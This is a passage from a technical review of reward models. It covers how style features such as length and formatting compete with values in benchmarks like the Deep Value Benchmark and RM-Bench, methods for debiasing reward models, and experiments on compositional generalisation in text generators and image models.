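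*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on nine general-purpose language models rather than on reward models. The models read the choices in a prompt and predicted the next one, without being trained on them. Other researchers have run related tests on trained reward models, mostly with length and formatting as the style.

### Eleven values and twenty pairs of styles

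Six of the benchmark's values come from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who described duties that hold unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. They are doing good, honesty, justice, not harming others, making up for past wrongs and self-improvement. The other five are the social values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values: security, conformity, tradition, care for the people one deals with and concern for everyone. Ashkinaze and colleagues rewrote each value as a rule for AI agents. One rule, for example, is that an agent should correct past errors.

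For the styles, the researchers asked GPT-4o to propose pairs of opposites that people might have preferences about without any moral significance. Removing duplicates left 38 pairs, including formal and informal address, and frequent and minimal feedback. Crowdworkers rated how shallow each difference seemed, how evenly people would divide over it and how widely it would apply. The researchers kept 20 pairs. Among ratings that classified a difference in the final set as one of either deep values or shallow preferences, 91% matched the researchers' classification.

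One trial concerns a lawyer choosing between AI agents. In every example, the lawyer chooses an agent that tries to prevent harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past mistakes and reports only when necessary. The test question swaps the styles, so that one agent prevents harm but rarely interrupts, and the other corrects mistakes and gives frequent feedback. The model has to predict which agent the lawyer would choose.

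The researchers built 400 such combinations of values, styles and settings. They tested each model on every combination with 5, 20 and 40 examples, asking ten questions at each count, each in a fresh prompt. That made 12,000 questions per model and about 105,000 usable answers in all.

Human participants also checked the texts. Twenty people learned which value a user preferred and then predicted which of two options the user would choose. They picked the option with that value in 91% of 200 trials. Another 21 people matched options to descriptions of their value and style, and were right in 98% of 210 trials, although they could have done this from the style alone. Language models scored 95% and 99% on the same two tasks, so both people and models could usually recognise a value once someone had named it.

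However, no group of people did the models' task of inferring the user's preference from examples, so the benchmark has a chance rate of 0.5 but no human rate to compare the models with.

### What the nine models chose

The models followed the value in 30% of cases on average, and the rate for each of the nine was significantly below 50%. The table shows each model's rate and the rates from a follow-up in which Ashkinaze and colleagues asked about 1,300 of the questions with different instructions.

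| Model | Plain question | Told to go by underlying values | Told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
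| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall. In three of five comparisons within a family, the smaller model followed the value more often, and the average absolute difference was 0.07. The rate stayed between 0.30 and 0.31 however many examples the models were given, as one would expect when value and style coincide in every example.

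Explicitly telling models to go by the user's underlying values, even where these conflict with shallow preferences, raised the average only from 0.30 to 0.33. Asking models to reason before answering lowered it to 0.25. Ashkinaze and colleagues read some of the explanations and found that the models often mentioned the style, which may have given it more weight.

How often models followed a value depended more on which value it was than on the size of the model or the number of examples. Models followed tradition in 51% of cases and concern for everyone in 42%, and followed honesty and self-improvement least often. In an exploratory analysis, they were more likely to follow values they rated as distinctive and less likely to follow ones they rated as popular.

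All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates are evidence of how language models can treat confounded features but poor evidence of how current models treat them.

### Why the style might win

Choosing the style isn't a logical error, because both readings fit every example. A lawyer who has picked frequent updates forty times may just want frequent updates, which would be a good reason to recommend the agent that sends them. The styles therefore aren't strictly neutral features. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the rates themselves.

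The way the team produced the texts may also have made the styles easier to spot. The prompt for writing the options prohibited naming the values but not the styles. In one published example, the style is adjusting the agent's behaviour "based on user interactions", and the option repeats those words. The value, not harming others, appears only as a phrase about minimising negative impacts on the people involved.

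The follow-up experiments suggest that models had trouble identifying the value behind the choices. They could pick the right option when told the value, but a general instruction to go by values barely helped, presumably because a model can't prioritize a value it hasn't identified.

Both options in a test question are new combinations, so a model that could only recognise the exact combinations from the examples would have no basis for a choice, and its rate would be near 0.5. The observed rate of 0.30 means these models must have carried something over from the old combinations to the new ones, and that the style influenced their choices more than the value did. If value and style contribute separately to the log-odds, the style's contribution was larger by about 0.85. This fits the idealised calculation in which the more strongly encoded of two confounded features gets more of the credit,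 although reading examples in a prompt is a different process from training weights.

The most natural explanation is that the models picked out the style as a separate factor and gave it too much weight. But a model could also get a rate of 0.30 by comparing each option's whole wording with that of earlier options, if phrases about style vary less across examples than phrases about values.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether the contributions of value and style are additive, because it has no pairs of options that share a style and differ only in the value.

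### Right and wrong answers in three styles

For trained reward models, the usual test of this kind is *RM-Bench* (2024). It has a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and for many prompts one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error. A language model rewrote the answers so that each exists in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the benchmark contains about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety.

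Each of the three correct versions meets each of the three incorrect ones, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer 1 extra point for its content, and adds 0.8 points for each step from concise to detailed and from detailed to formatted. If the score is additive, the correct answer's lead is as follows:

| Style of correct answer | Against concise wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer | Against formatted wrong answer |
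|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Detailed | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Formatted | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The diagonal makes up the Normal split, where both answers have the same style. The three comparisons below it are the Easy split, where the correct answer is more elaborate. The three above it are the Hard split, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. With these numbers, the reward model gets eight of nine comparisons right. If the content lead were only 0.5, the model would get all three Hard comparisons wrong and the other six right.

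An additive style term therefore cancels on the Normal split and leaves its accuracy unchanged. It raises Easy accuracy and lowers Hard accuracy, to below 50% if the term is large enough. If style contributes nothing, all three splits have the same accuracy.

In the benchmark's own 2024 tests of nearly 40 reward models, even the best struggled to beat chance when style favored the wrong answer. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained a reward model from the language model Gemma 2 9B on a public dataset of about 75,000 comparisons. The reward model scored 87.6% on the benchmark's Easy split, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

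These three figures are close to what an additive style term would produce. The log-odds of a correct choice are 1.96 for Easy and −0.31 for Hard. If style moves the log-odds up and down by the same amount, Normal accuracy should lie halfway between, at 0.82, which corresponds to 69.5%. The actual figure is only about one point higher. (This is a rough check, since it assumes a particular spread of content leads, and both splits mix one-step and two-step differences in style.)

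The benchmark splits safety prompts by whether the model should refuse or answer, which makes five categories. The same calculation comes within 2.5 points of the actual figure in four of them, but for chat it gives 66.8% instead of 73.2%. A proper test would use scores instead of accuracies. If the score is additive, a correct answer outscores its incorrect counterpart by the same number of points in all three styles. Even this test depends on how the answers are rewritten, because a concise version might omit the step that contained the error.

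Many newer results give only an average over the splits. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% for an eight-billion-parameter judge, with 73.1% on chat, 75.9% on mathematics, 63.2% on code and 92.4% on safety. Before comparing two answers, the judge writes down how they differ and labels each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting normally count as immaterial, so the judge separates content from style in the text it writes. In the same comparison, an older reward model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scores 87.6% on the general benchmark RewardBench and 67.1% on *RM-Bench*. Some of that drop may come from subtler errors in the answers rather than from style.

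The best available score is probably higher than 76.1%, because the comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Their developers trained them on 26 million curated comparisons, and Wang and colleagues describe them as having state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting. Averages like these also hide how much a model's accuracy depends on style, which matters most here. The Gemma reward model would have the same overall score of 66.9% if it ignored style completely and scored 66.9% on every split.

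### Training on pairs that should tie

One way to remove a style term is to train the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in style and are labelled as ties. In the earlier example, honesty and friendliness always occurred together and were jointly worth 3 points. Adding a tie between a friendly dishonest answer and a blunt dishonest one sets the value of friendliness to 0. If the score is additive, honesty must then be worth all 3 points.

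The usual training loss handles ties easily. With a target probability of one half, the loss for a score gap of $d$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest when $d = 0$. Wang and colleagues cite a recent proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a log-linear model, ties between equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features reduce reliance on those features without degrading what the model learns about the relevant ones.

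Such pairs are hard to find without a list of every irrelevant feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome that needs only a list of the features that should matter. For each question, a language model names these features, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the better version is labeled as preferred. These pairs teach the reward model to respond to each relevant feature individually.

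A rewrite may still change the style, since a less clear answer is often longer. Crome therefore also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question. For example, the amateur writer's two answers about a short story might appear as replies to a question about boiling eggs, where both are useless and the label is a tie. Crome does the same with pairs from the original dataset. This should teach the reward model that differences in length or tone have no value of their own.

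Training on these ties helps with ordinary questions only if the effect generalizes to on-topic answers. The reward model could fit the ties by giving every off-topic answer the same low score while still rewarding length in on-topic answers, which would be an interaction between relevance and length. If length instead makes a single contribution to the reward across all questions, fitting the ties reduces that contribution everywhere.

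Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points over standard methods, with gains of up to 13.2 points in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. These gains are consistent with a shared style term, but they combine the effects of the ties and the rewritten pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that Srivastava and colleagues didn't test Crome on *RM-Bench*, where a change in the gap between Easy and Hard would have shown how much of the improvement came from ignoring style.

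### Discarding the style before scoring

Developers could remove information about style from a reward model's input instead of teaching the model to ignore it. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) first train a network to compress each text into two groups of numbers and reconstruct the text from both. Training penalises any statistical dependence between one of the groups and a label for the style. They then train a reward model on that group alone.

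They prove that, given enough variation in the texts, this approach can recover all the information that is independent of the style label. But the recovered numbers may mix honesty, kindness and everything else in any reversible way, so the theorem covers separating style from the rest, but not separating one value from another.

Ng and colleagues tested their method, CARD, on two artificial biases. For the first, they took questions in which the user suggests an answer and added "Yes, you are right." to some replies. In training, the phrase usually came with correct replies, and the test data weakened this link to varying degrees. For the second, they used shoe reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. In training, positive reviews went with mentions of colour and negative ones with mentions of size. The test data varied this pairing, up to a complete reversal.

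| Lowest accuracy over all test conditions | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Earlier debiasing method | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The plain model's accuracy of 0.31 on the reviews is close to the language models' rate on the test of values and styles, and has a similar explanation. If the lowest accuracy occurred where the pairing was fully reversed, the model followed the mention of colour or size about 69% of the time, against the actual content of the review. Here a trained reward model carried the wrong feature over to new combinations, although it was a small model built on embeddings from the older language model BERT.

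Separating the two groups of numbers explains only part of the improvement. When Ng and colleagues trained a reward model on both groups together, its lowest accuracy was 0.55, so 24 of the 29 points came from switching to the compressed representation. Discarding the style group raised the lowest accuracy to 0.60 and had a clearer effect on a direct measure of reliance on the two concepts, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. The separation was also incomplete, since a reward model trained on the style group alone had a lowest accuracy of 0.53.

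If the method separated value from style strictly, it would also discard any value that is correlated with a style in the data, because that value isn't independent of the style label. This may be one reason CARD reached only 0.60 on reviews whose sentiment was correlated with colour and size throughout training.

Ng and colleagues offer another theorem for cases where nobody can label the style. If each rater's judgement is a weighted sum of some of the underlying features, and these sums vary enough between raters, then the features that all raters care about are recoverable. But if length sways every rater, it will be among those features, and the data will not distinguish it from a value.

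### Reweighting the training data

In the public dataset that Wang and colleagues used, an answer's length helps to predict whether it wins a comparison. Such a pattern can be mild, since the longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of the time in a count of open datasets that they cite, but reward models amplify it. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by reweighting the existing comparisons, without adding new ones.

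To find out which comparisons to change, they started from the trained reward model and sampled many slightly different settings of its parameters that still fit the data well. Across these samples, they measured how the loss on each training comparison varies together with the loss on each split of *RM-Bench*. The result is the comparison's susceptibility:

$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

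Here $\phi$ is the loss on a split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on comparison $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. A negative susceptibility for the Hard split means giving comparison $j$ more weight should make the model better at Hard comparisons.

They then calculated the smallest change in the comparisons' weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss. Raising the Easy loss makes sense because some of the model's success on the Easy set comes from style. About 5% of the new weights were negative, and for those comparisons they swapped the winner and the loser. Finally, they retrained the reward model with the new weights.

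| Category | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

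The overall row looks as if a separate style term shrank. By the log-odds calculation above, the style term fell by about two thirds, while Normal accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which has different prompts and answers, fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. Neither benchmark is an independent test, because the team used *RM-Bench* to calculate the weights and looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings.

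The effect of style seems to depend on the kind of request, which is an interaction. The same reweighting removed the average advantage of elaborate answers in chat, left it unchanged in code, and turned it into a large disadvantage on safety prompts that the model should answer. If style contributed the same amount in every category, the gap between Easy and Hard should have moved in the same direction in all of them.

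Even in chat, the model's scores still depended on style after the reweighting. If they didn't, accuracy should be the same on all three splits. Easy and Hard are almost equal after the change, but both are more than 8 points below Normal. Style must still affect many of these comparisons, with effects that cancel on average. Detail might now lower an answer's score while formatting raises it, or the direction of the effect might vary from prompt to prompt. The weights are compatible with the first explanation. Comparisons in which the winner was much longer tended to lose weight, but among pairs of similar length, Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between a comparison's weight and its formatting. They also tried reweighting by length alone, which overcorrected and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more.

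The collapse on safety prompts came largely from reducing the weight of comparisons that penalize refusals. On these prompts the right answer is a full response and the wrong one is a refusal, which tends to be short. The training data contained 2,112 comparisons in which a short refusal lost to an answer at least twice as long. A reward model can learn from these comparisons that refusing a reasonable request is bad, but also that longer is better, and the reweighting cut their average weight to 0.27. When Wang and colleagues reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the loss of accuracy on the Easy split for this category shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, with no loss in the overall improvement on Hard. So the reweighting had weakened a value-laden feature, the penalty for refusing reasonable requests, along with the preference for length that was confounded with it.

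Setting separate targets for each category avoided most of this damage. With 15 targets instead of three, accuracy on Easy fell by only 1.7 points for safety prompts that the model should answer. Overall accuracy was 82.0% on Easy, 71.2% on Normal and 52.6% on Hard. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped to 73.1%, a larger drop than with three targets.

The team also reused the comparison weights calculated for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to retrain other models. Hard accuracy rose from 41.5% to 57.6% for a smaller Gemma model and from 44.3% to 57.9% for a larger one. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, it rose only from 46.6% to 49.4%. Llama had learned nearly as strong a style bias from the same comparisons, but reweighting them did much less to remove it.

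## Experiments on combinations left out of training

*RM-Bench* and similar benchmarks show how much style affects a reward model's judgments, but they don't control which combinations of content and style the model saw in training. To test compositional generalisation, researchers have to control this before training starts. They choose a pair of features, such as honesty and kindness, and remove every answer that has both from the training data, while keeping answers that are honest but harsh or kind but dishonest. After training, they compare the model's accuracy on honest, kind answers with its accuracy on combinations it saw in training.

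An ordinary held-out test set has new texts but the same combinations as the training data, so a table with one entry for each of the amateur writer's sixteen kinds of answer could get the best possible score on it.

Accuracy could also drop on the withheld pairing because those answers are harder to judge. A second model trained on every combination and tested on the same answers would control for this.

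A brief literature search found no study that applies this design to a reward model, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from text generators and image classifiers, most of which are much weaker than current systems.

### Text generators given unseen pairings

Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, trained small GPT-2 models to write news articles to order. A command could ask for one of four topics and one of three lengths. For each topic in turn, the researchers removed the length from all training commands about that topic. The generator might then see commands for short business articles and for sports articles, but never for a short sports article. (Short sports articles themselves stayed in the training data.)

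The experiments compared two methods. One fine-tunes the generator to continue from the command. The other, FUDGE-NL, uses a separate classifier to estimate, word by word, how likely the text so far is to fit the command, and favours words that raise this estimate.

The fine-tuned generator got both topic and length right 61.2% of the time when trained on all commands, and 59.3% of the time on pairings left out of its training. FUDGE-NL fell from 91.4% to 54.8%. On Yelp reviews, with five levels of sentiment and five lengths, the fine-tuned generator went from 54.7% to 53.7% and FUDGE-NL from 64.0% to 4.6%. A generator that ignored the command would be right 4% of the time if all 25 combinations were equally common, so FUDGE-NL's classifier was giving almost no useful guidance on the unseen combinations.

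The result for FUDGE-NL is discouraging because its classifier, like a reward model, scores a text against a request. But the classifier was a small GPT-2 model that had to evaluate unfinished texts, and it was trained on true and false commands rather than human choices. It also scored each command as a whole. The original FUDGE has a separate classifier for each feature and multiplies their probabilities, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that version on unseen pairings.

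In *Seen to Unseen*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on dialogue. Each reply had one of six emotions and one of four purposes, such as asking a question. They used 18 of the 24 pairings for training and the other six for testing. CTRL, a method that puts labels for the desired features in front of the text, expressed the right emotion in 71.3% of replies for familiar pairings and 67.3% for unseen ones. Its accuracy on purpose fell from 43.2% to 33.5%.

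The paper's own method, DCG, lost only 0.4 points on emotion and 0.1 on purpose. It uses one shared network to convert all labels into prompts, and learns to make the actual reply more likely under the correct labels than under altered ones. Without this contrast, its emotion accuracy on unseen pairings dropped from 70.7% to 60.4%. However, some of the altered labels were unseen pairings, so those pairings weren't completely absent from training. The comparison also had no control trained on all 24 pairings.

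DCG's advantage didn't carry over to a harder test. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested ten methods on four collections of reviews with 8 to 40 combinations of features. They withheld combinations from training in three ways. The easiest split withholds one combination at a time. A harder one withholds half, chosen to make the pairings in training and testing as different as possible. The hardest keeps only enough combinations for every feature to appear in training.

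The table gives the average accuracy on the requested features, in per cent, for familiar and then withheld combinations.

| Method | One withheld | Half withheld | As few as possible in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| Distribution-Lens | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |

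DCG lost 3 points when one combination was left out of training and almost 20 when most were. A small drop when few combinations are withheld is therefore weak evidence that a method can combine features in general. Zhong and colleagues add that choosing the withheld combinations at random often greatly understates the problem, because the training and test sets then contain similar pairings.

Distribution-Lens trains a separate module for each feature and then searches for texts that have all the features. It was the most accurate of the four on familiar combinations, but its accuracy fell the most on withheld ones, by about 29 points even on the easiest split. Training the modules separately did not guarantee that they would work together on new combinations.

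### Image models and pairings that stay hard

The largest experiment of this kind is in computer vision. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models to label features of pictured objects, such as shape, size and colour. A prediction counted as correct only if every label was right.

The experiments test two kinds of missing combination. In the easier kind, training lacks small blue cubes, for example, but includes small cubes, blue cubes and other small blue objects, so the model has seen every pair of features in the test picture. In the harder kind, training has no small cubes, so the model has to combine two features it has never seen together. On two of the six datasets, most models labelled almost every picture correctly in the easier case but struggled in the harder one. A model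 could pass the easier test by memorising pairs, so only the harder test requires it to separate all the features.

Almost every model had perfect accuracy on combinations seen in training. The next table gives percentage accuracy on withheld combinations for four of the datasets and three designs based on the same standard image network.

| Dataset | One network for all labels | Separate first layers, shared core | Separate network for each label |
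|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

Separating the network by label helped on all four datasets, and much of the gain came from separating little more than the first layer. A separate network for each label still got more than half of the withheld cases wrong on Cars3D. Training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't change the overall pattern.

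Some pairings, such as shape with size, stayed harder than others for most models. This could also happen in text if two features affect the same words. For example, wording that makes a criticism kinder can also make it less clear, so honesty and kindness may be harder to combine than honesty and length.

New combinations could be harder for reward models than for these image models, because the image models were trained on a separate label for each feature, while a reward model is trained only on which of two answers was preferred. But a reward model usually starts from a language model trained on many texts that combine honesty with kindness, which could make new combinations easier. In the image experiments, models pretrained on photographs generally did worse than models trained from scratch, but the photographs had little in common with the mostly artificial test images.

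### New requests and new users

Several studies test whether reward models or chatbots can handle unfamiliar preferences, which differs from handling unfamiliar combinations. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,097 tasks, each with four answers that vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each task also has four versions of the prompt, each calling for a different answer. In a task about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community workshop.

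A reward model that always ranked the four styles in the same order would choose correctly in 50% of pairs and pick the best of four answers 25% of the time, since each answer is right for one version of the prompt and wrong for the other three. Of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested, the best scored 70.0% on pairs, and the highest score for picking the best of four was 49.3%. The leading models therefore score a style differently depending on the request, which is an interaction between prompt and answer, but they often get it wrong. They are also sensitive to phrasing. The model with the best score on pairs gave the same ranking for three wordings of the same request only 58% of the time.

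*RMGAP* tests existing reward models on new requests, not on combinations withheld from training. Nobody controlled which requests and styles appeared together in the models' training data. When a model fails on a request and style, that pairing might have been missing from its training data, or the model might have seen it many times and learned it badly.

*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing new mixtures of values. The researchers trained a chatbot, Janus, on about 197,000 system messages, the standing instructions a chatbot reads before the user's request. Each message combined values from four areas: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. On 921 new messages, human judges rated Janus's answers as good as or better than those of Mistral 7B Instruct in 75.2% of comparisons,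 GPT-3.5 Turbo in 72.4% and GPT-4 in 66.4%.

The training messages contained almost 800,000 distinct descriptions of values, written by a language model, and the researchers didn't hold out particular combinations for the test. A new message might therefore contain new values, familiar values in a new combination, or a rewording of a training message. These comparisons also evaluate a chatbot's answers rather than a reward model's scores. But Lee and colleagues did train a reward model on the same data, using answers written for other system messages as the rejected ones. Researchers could test that reward model on an unseen combination by retraining it without any message that combines, for example, a playful style with expert background knowledge.

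Studies of personalised reward models mostly test them on new users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns a set of scores that all users share and gives each new user their own weights on them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) does much the same, and defines its simulated users by seven preference attributes. A new user may have an unusual set of weights, but the answers being scored can still contain the same combinations of features as the training data.

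*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a reward model's parts can be recombined for new preferences. The model has several scoring components, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one counts for a given prompt. Adjusting the router on 50 examples of a new preference improved results on a personalisation test by 25.8 points if training had encouraged the experts to specialise, and by 9.6 points if it hadn't. The architecture and adjustment procedure were the same, so the specialised experts were easier to recombine. But the router was adjusted on examples of the new preference, whereas a reward model has no examples of a pairing withheld from training.

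### A test on the amateur writer's sixteen answers

An experiment with two training sets drawn from the sixteen answers could distinguish between the four ways of scoring from the first section. One set leaves out all four answers that are both honest and kind. The other leaves out only the honest, kind, formal, long answer, so it keeps three answers that are both honest and kind. Both sets also include honest answers that aren't kind and kind answers that aren't honest, whereas no example in the Deep Value Benchmark separates the value from the style.

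After training, the researchers measure how much higher the reward model scores the honest, kind, formal, long answer than the same answer in a harsh tone. If people judge by $3h + k$, kindness always helps, and they score the kind answer 1 point higher. If they dislike flattery and judge by $3h - k + 2hk$, the difference is also 1 point, because the two rules disagree only about dishonest answers.

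The predictions below assume that comparisons are spread evenly over the remaining answers, that there are enough comparisons to remove chance errors, and that all weights start at zero. The similarity-based model measures how alike two answers are by giving equal weight to the share of the four features they have in common and to whether they match exactly.

| Lead of the kind answer, in points | Pairing withheld, kindness always helps | Pairing withheld, people dislike flattery | One answer withheld, kindness always helps | One answer withheld, people dislike flattery |
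|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Table | −1.7 | −2.3 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| Additive score | +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| Pairwise interactions | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Similarity to stored cases | −0.6 | −1.8 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The table gives a missing answer the average score of the answers it contains, which is always too low here. The similarity-based model's scores are also biased downward, but less so. That model would do better in the last column if it also counted shared pairs of features. The additive and pairwise scores differ only in the last column, where three examples of honest kindness let the pairwise model learn the interaction. When the whole pairing is missing, no comparison provides evidence about the interaction, as in the earlier example of honesty and friendliness.

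A reward model built from a language model might still get +1 in the second column, because the language model was trained on plenty of text about flattery. That result would be useful to developers, but the reward model would be using what was already learned about this combination instead of deriving the score from the parts.

To rule out prior knowledge, researchers could repeat the test with features that have no obvious connection, such as mentioning a colour and mentioning a size, and use a formula to decide which answer is preferred. If the model's score on the withheld pairing fits the formula, that would be much better evidence that the model combines a separate contribution from each feature.

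The experiment also needs the control described earlier, a reward model trained on all sixteen kinds of answer with the same number of comparisons. If this model also gets the honest, kind answers wrong, the errors aren't caused by leaving that pairing out of training.

Four yes-or-no features have 24 possible pairings, counting honest with kind and honest with harsh separately. Withholding each pairing in turn would take 24 reward models plus the control. Researchers should report results for each pairing, because an average could hide one that is much harder than the rest.

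## Reward models built from separate scores

The test on the amateur writer's sixteen answers would show whether an ordinary reward model combines separate contributions from honesty and kindness. Developers can also build a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of several smaller scores. Such a model is additive in the smaller scores by design, but whether it is also additive in honesty and kindness depends on what those scores measure.

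### Fourteen numbers for each answer

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) replaces the question of which answer people would prefer with thirteen easier ones. For each question, a language model reads the conversation and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Eight of the questions cover helpfulness, specificity, factual accuracy, relevance, readability, ease of understanding, level of detail and grasp of the user's intent. The other five cover whether the answer considers the user's context, whether it considers individual preferences, and whether it is biased, repetitive or too long. Each question has its own prompt, so the language model gives one rating at a time. The thirteen ratings are used as features, and the answer's length, which a program can count, is the fourteenth.

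The researchers rescaled each feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. They then fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers in each comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(x,y_1) - r_c(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Here $r_c$ is the rescaled value of feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with an additive score. Training adjusts only the 14 weights, not the language model that gives the ratings.

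Suppose the model compares two answers to the amateur writer using only three features. With invented numbers, ratings for honesty and kindness average 6, ratings for detail average 5, and all three have a standard deviation of 2.

| | Honesty | Kindness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Blunt honest answer, rating → rescaled | 9 → 1.5 | 3 → −1.5 | 6 → 0.5 |
| Flattery, rating → rescaled | 3 → −1.5 | 9 → 1.5 | 4 → −0.5 |
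| Contribution to the honest answer's lead | +3.6 | −1.5 | +0.3 |

The blunt honest answer leads by 2.4 points, so the model predicts that 92% of people would choose it.

An answer that is as honest and detailed as the blunt one but scores 9 for kindness gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 more points. This holds even if the training comparisons contained no answers that were both honest and kind, as long as the language model can rate honesty and kindness when they occur together.

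Like any additive score, though, the model adds the same 1.5 points when an answer becomes kinder, whether or not the answer is honest. To penalise flattery, the developers would have to add another question, such as whether the tone fits.

### Tests of generalisation and over-optimisation

Go and colleagues used 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with a chatbot, and 20,000 from SHP, which contains replies to online posts. They built one version of their reward model with ratings from GPT-3.5 and another with ratings from Flan-T5-XL, a model with three billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL as a standard reward model.

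A reward model is over-optimised when selecting higher-scoring answers no longer yields better ones by the standard the scores were meant to capture. To measure this, the team treated an existing reward model as the true standard and used its scores to label comparisons. They trained new models on these labels, used each one to pick the best of a growing number of answers, and checked whether the existing model's scores rose along with the new model's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two always rose together.

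The researchers also had Claude 2 compare each reward model's top choice from 16 answers with a random one of the 16. These win rates come from models trained on the original human judgements.

| Reward model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 ratings | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 ratings | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
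| Standard, fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Flan-T5 rows. In the over-optimisation test, the GPT-3.5 version chose among at most 16 answers, while the others chose among up to 256, so its correlations come from an easier test. On SHP, the two Flan-T5 models' win rates differ by only 1.6 points, with standard errors of 4.5 and 3.7 points.

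To test generalisation, the team trained pairs of models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, then used one model in each pair to pick answers and the other to score them. Compositional models agreed with each other much more closely than standard ones, and their agreement was stable with a little over 500 comparisons. They were also closer to reference reward models that other developers had trained on larger datasets.

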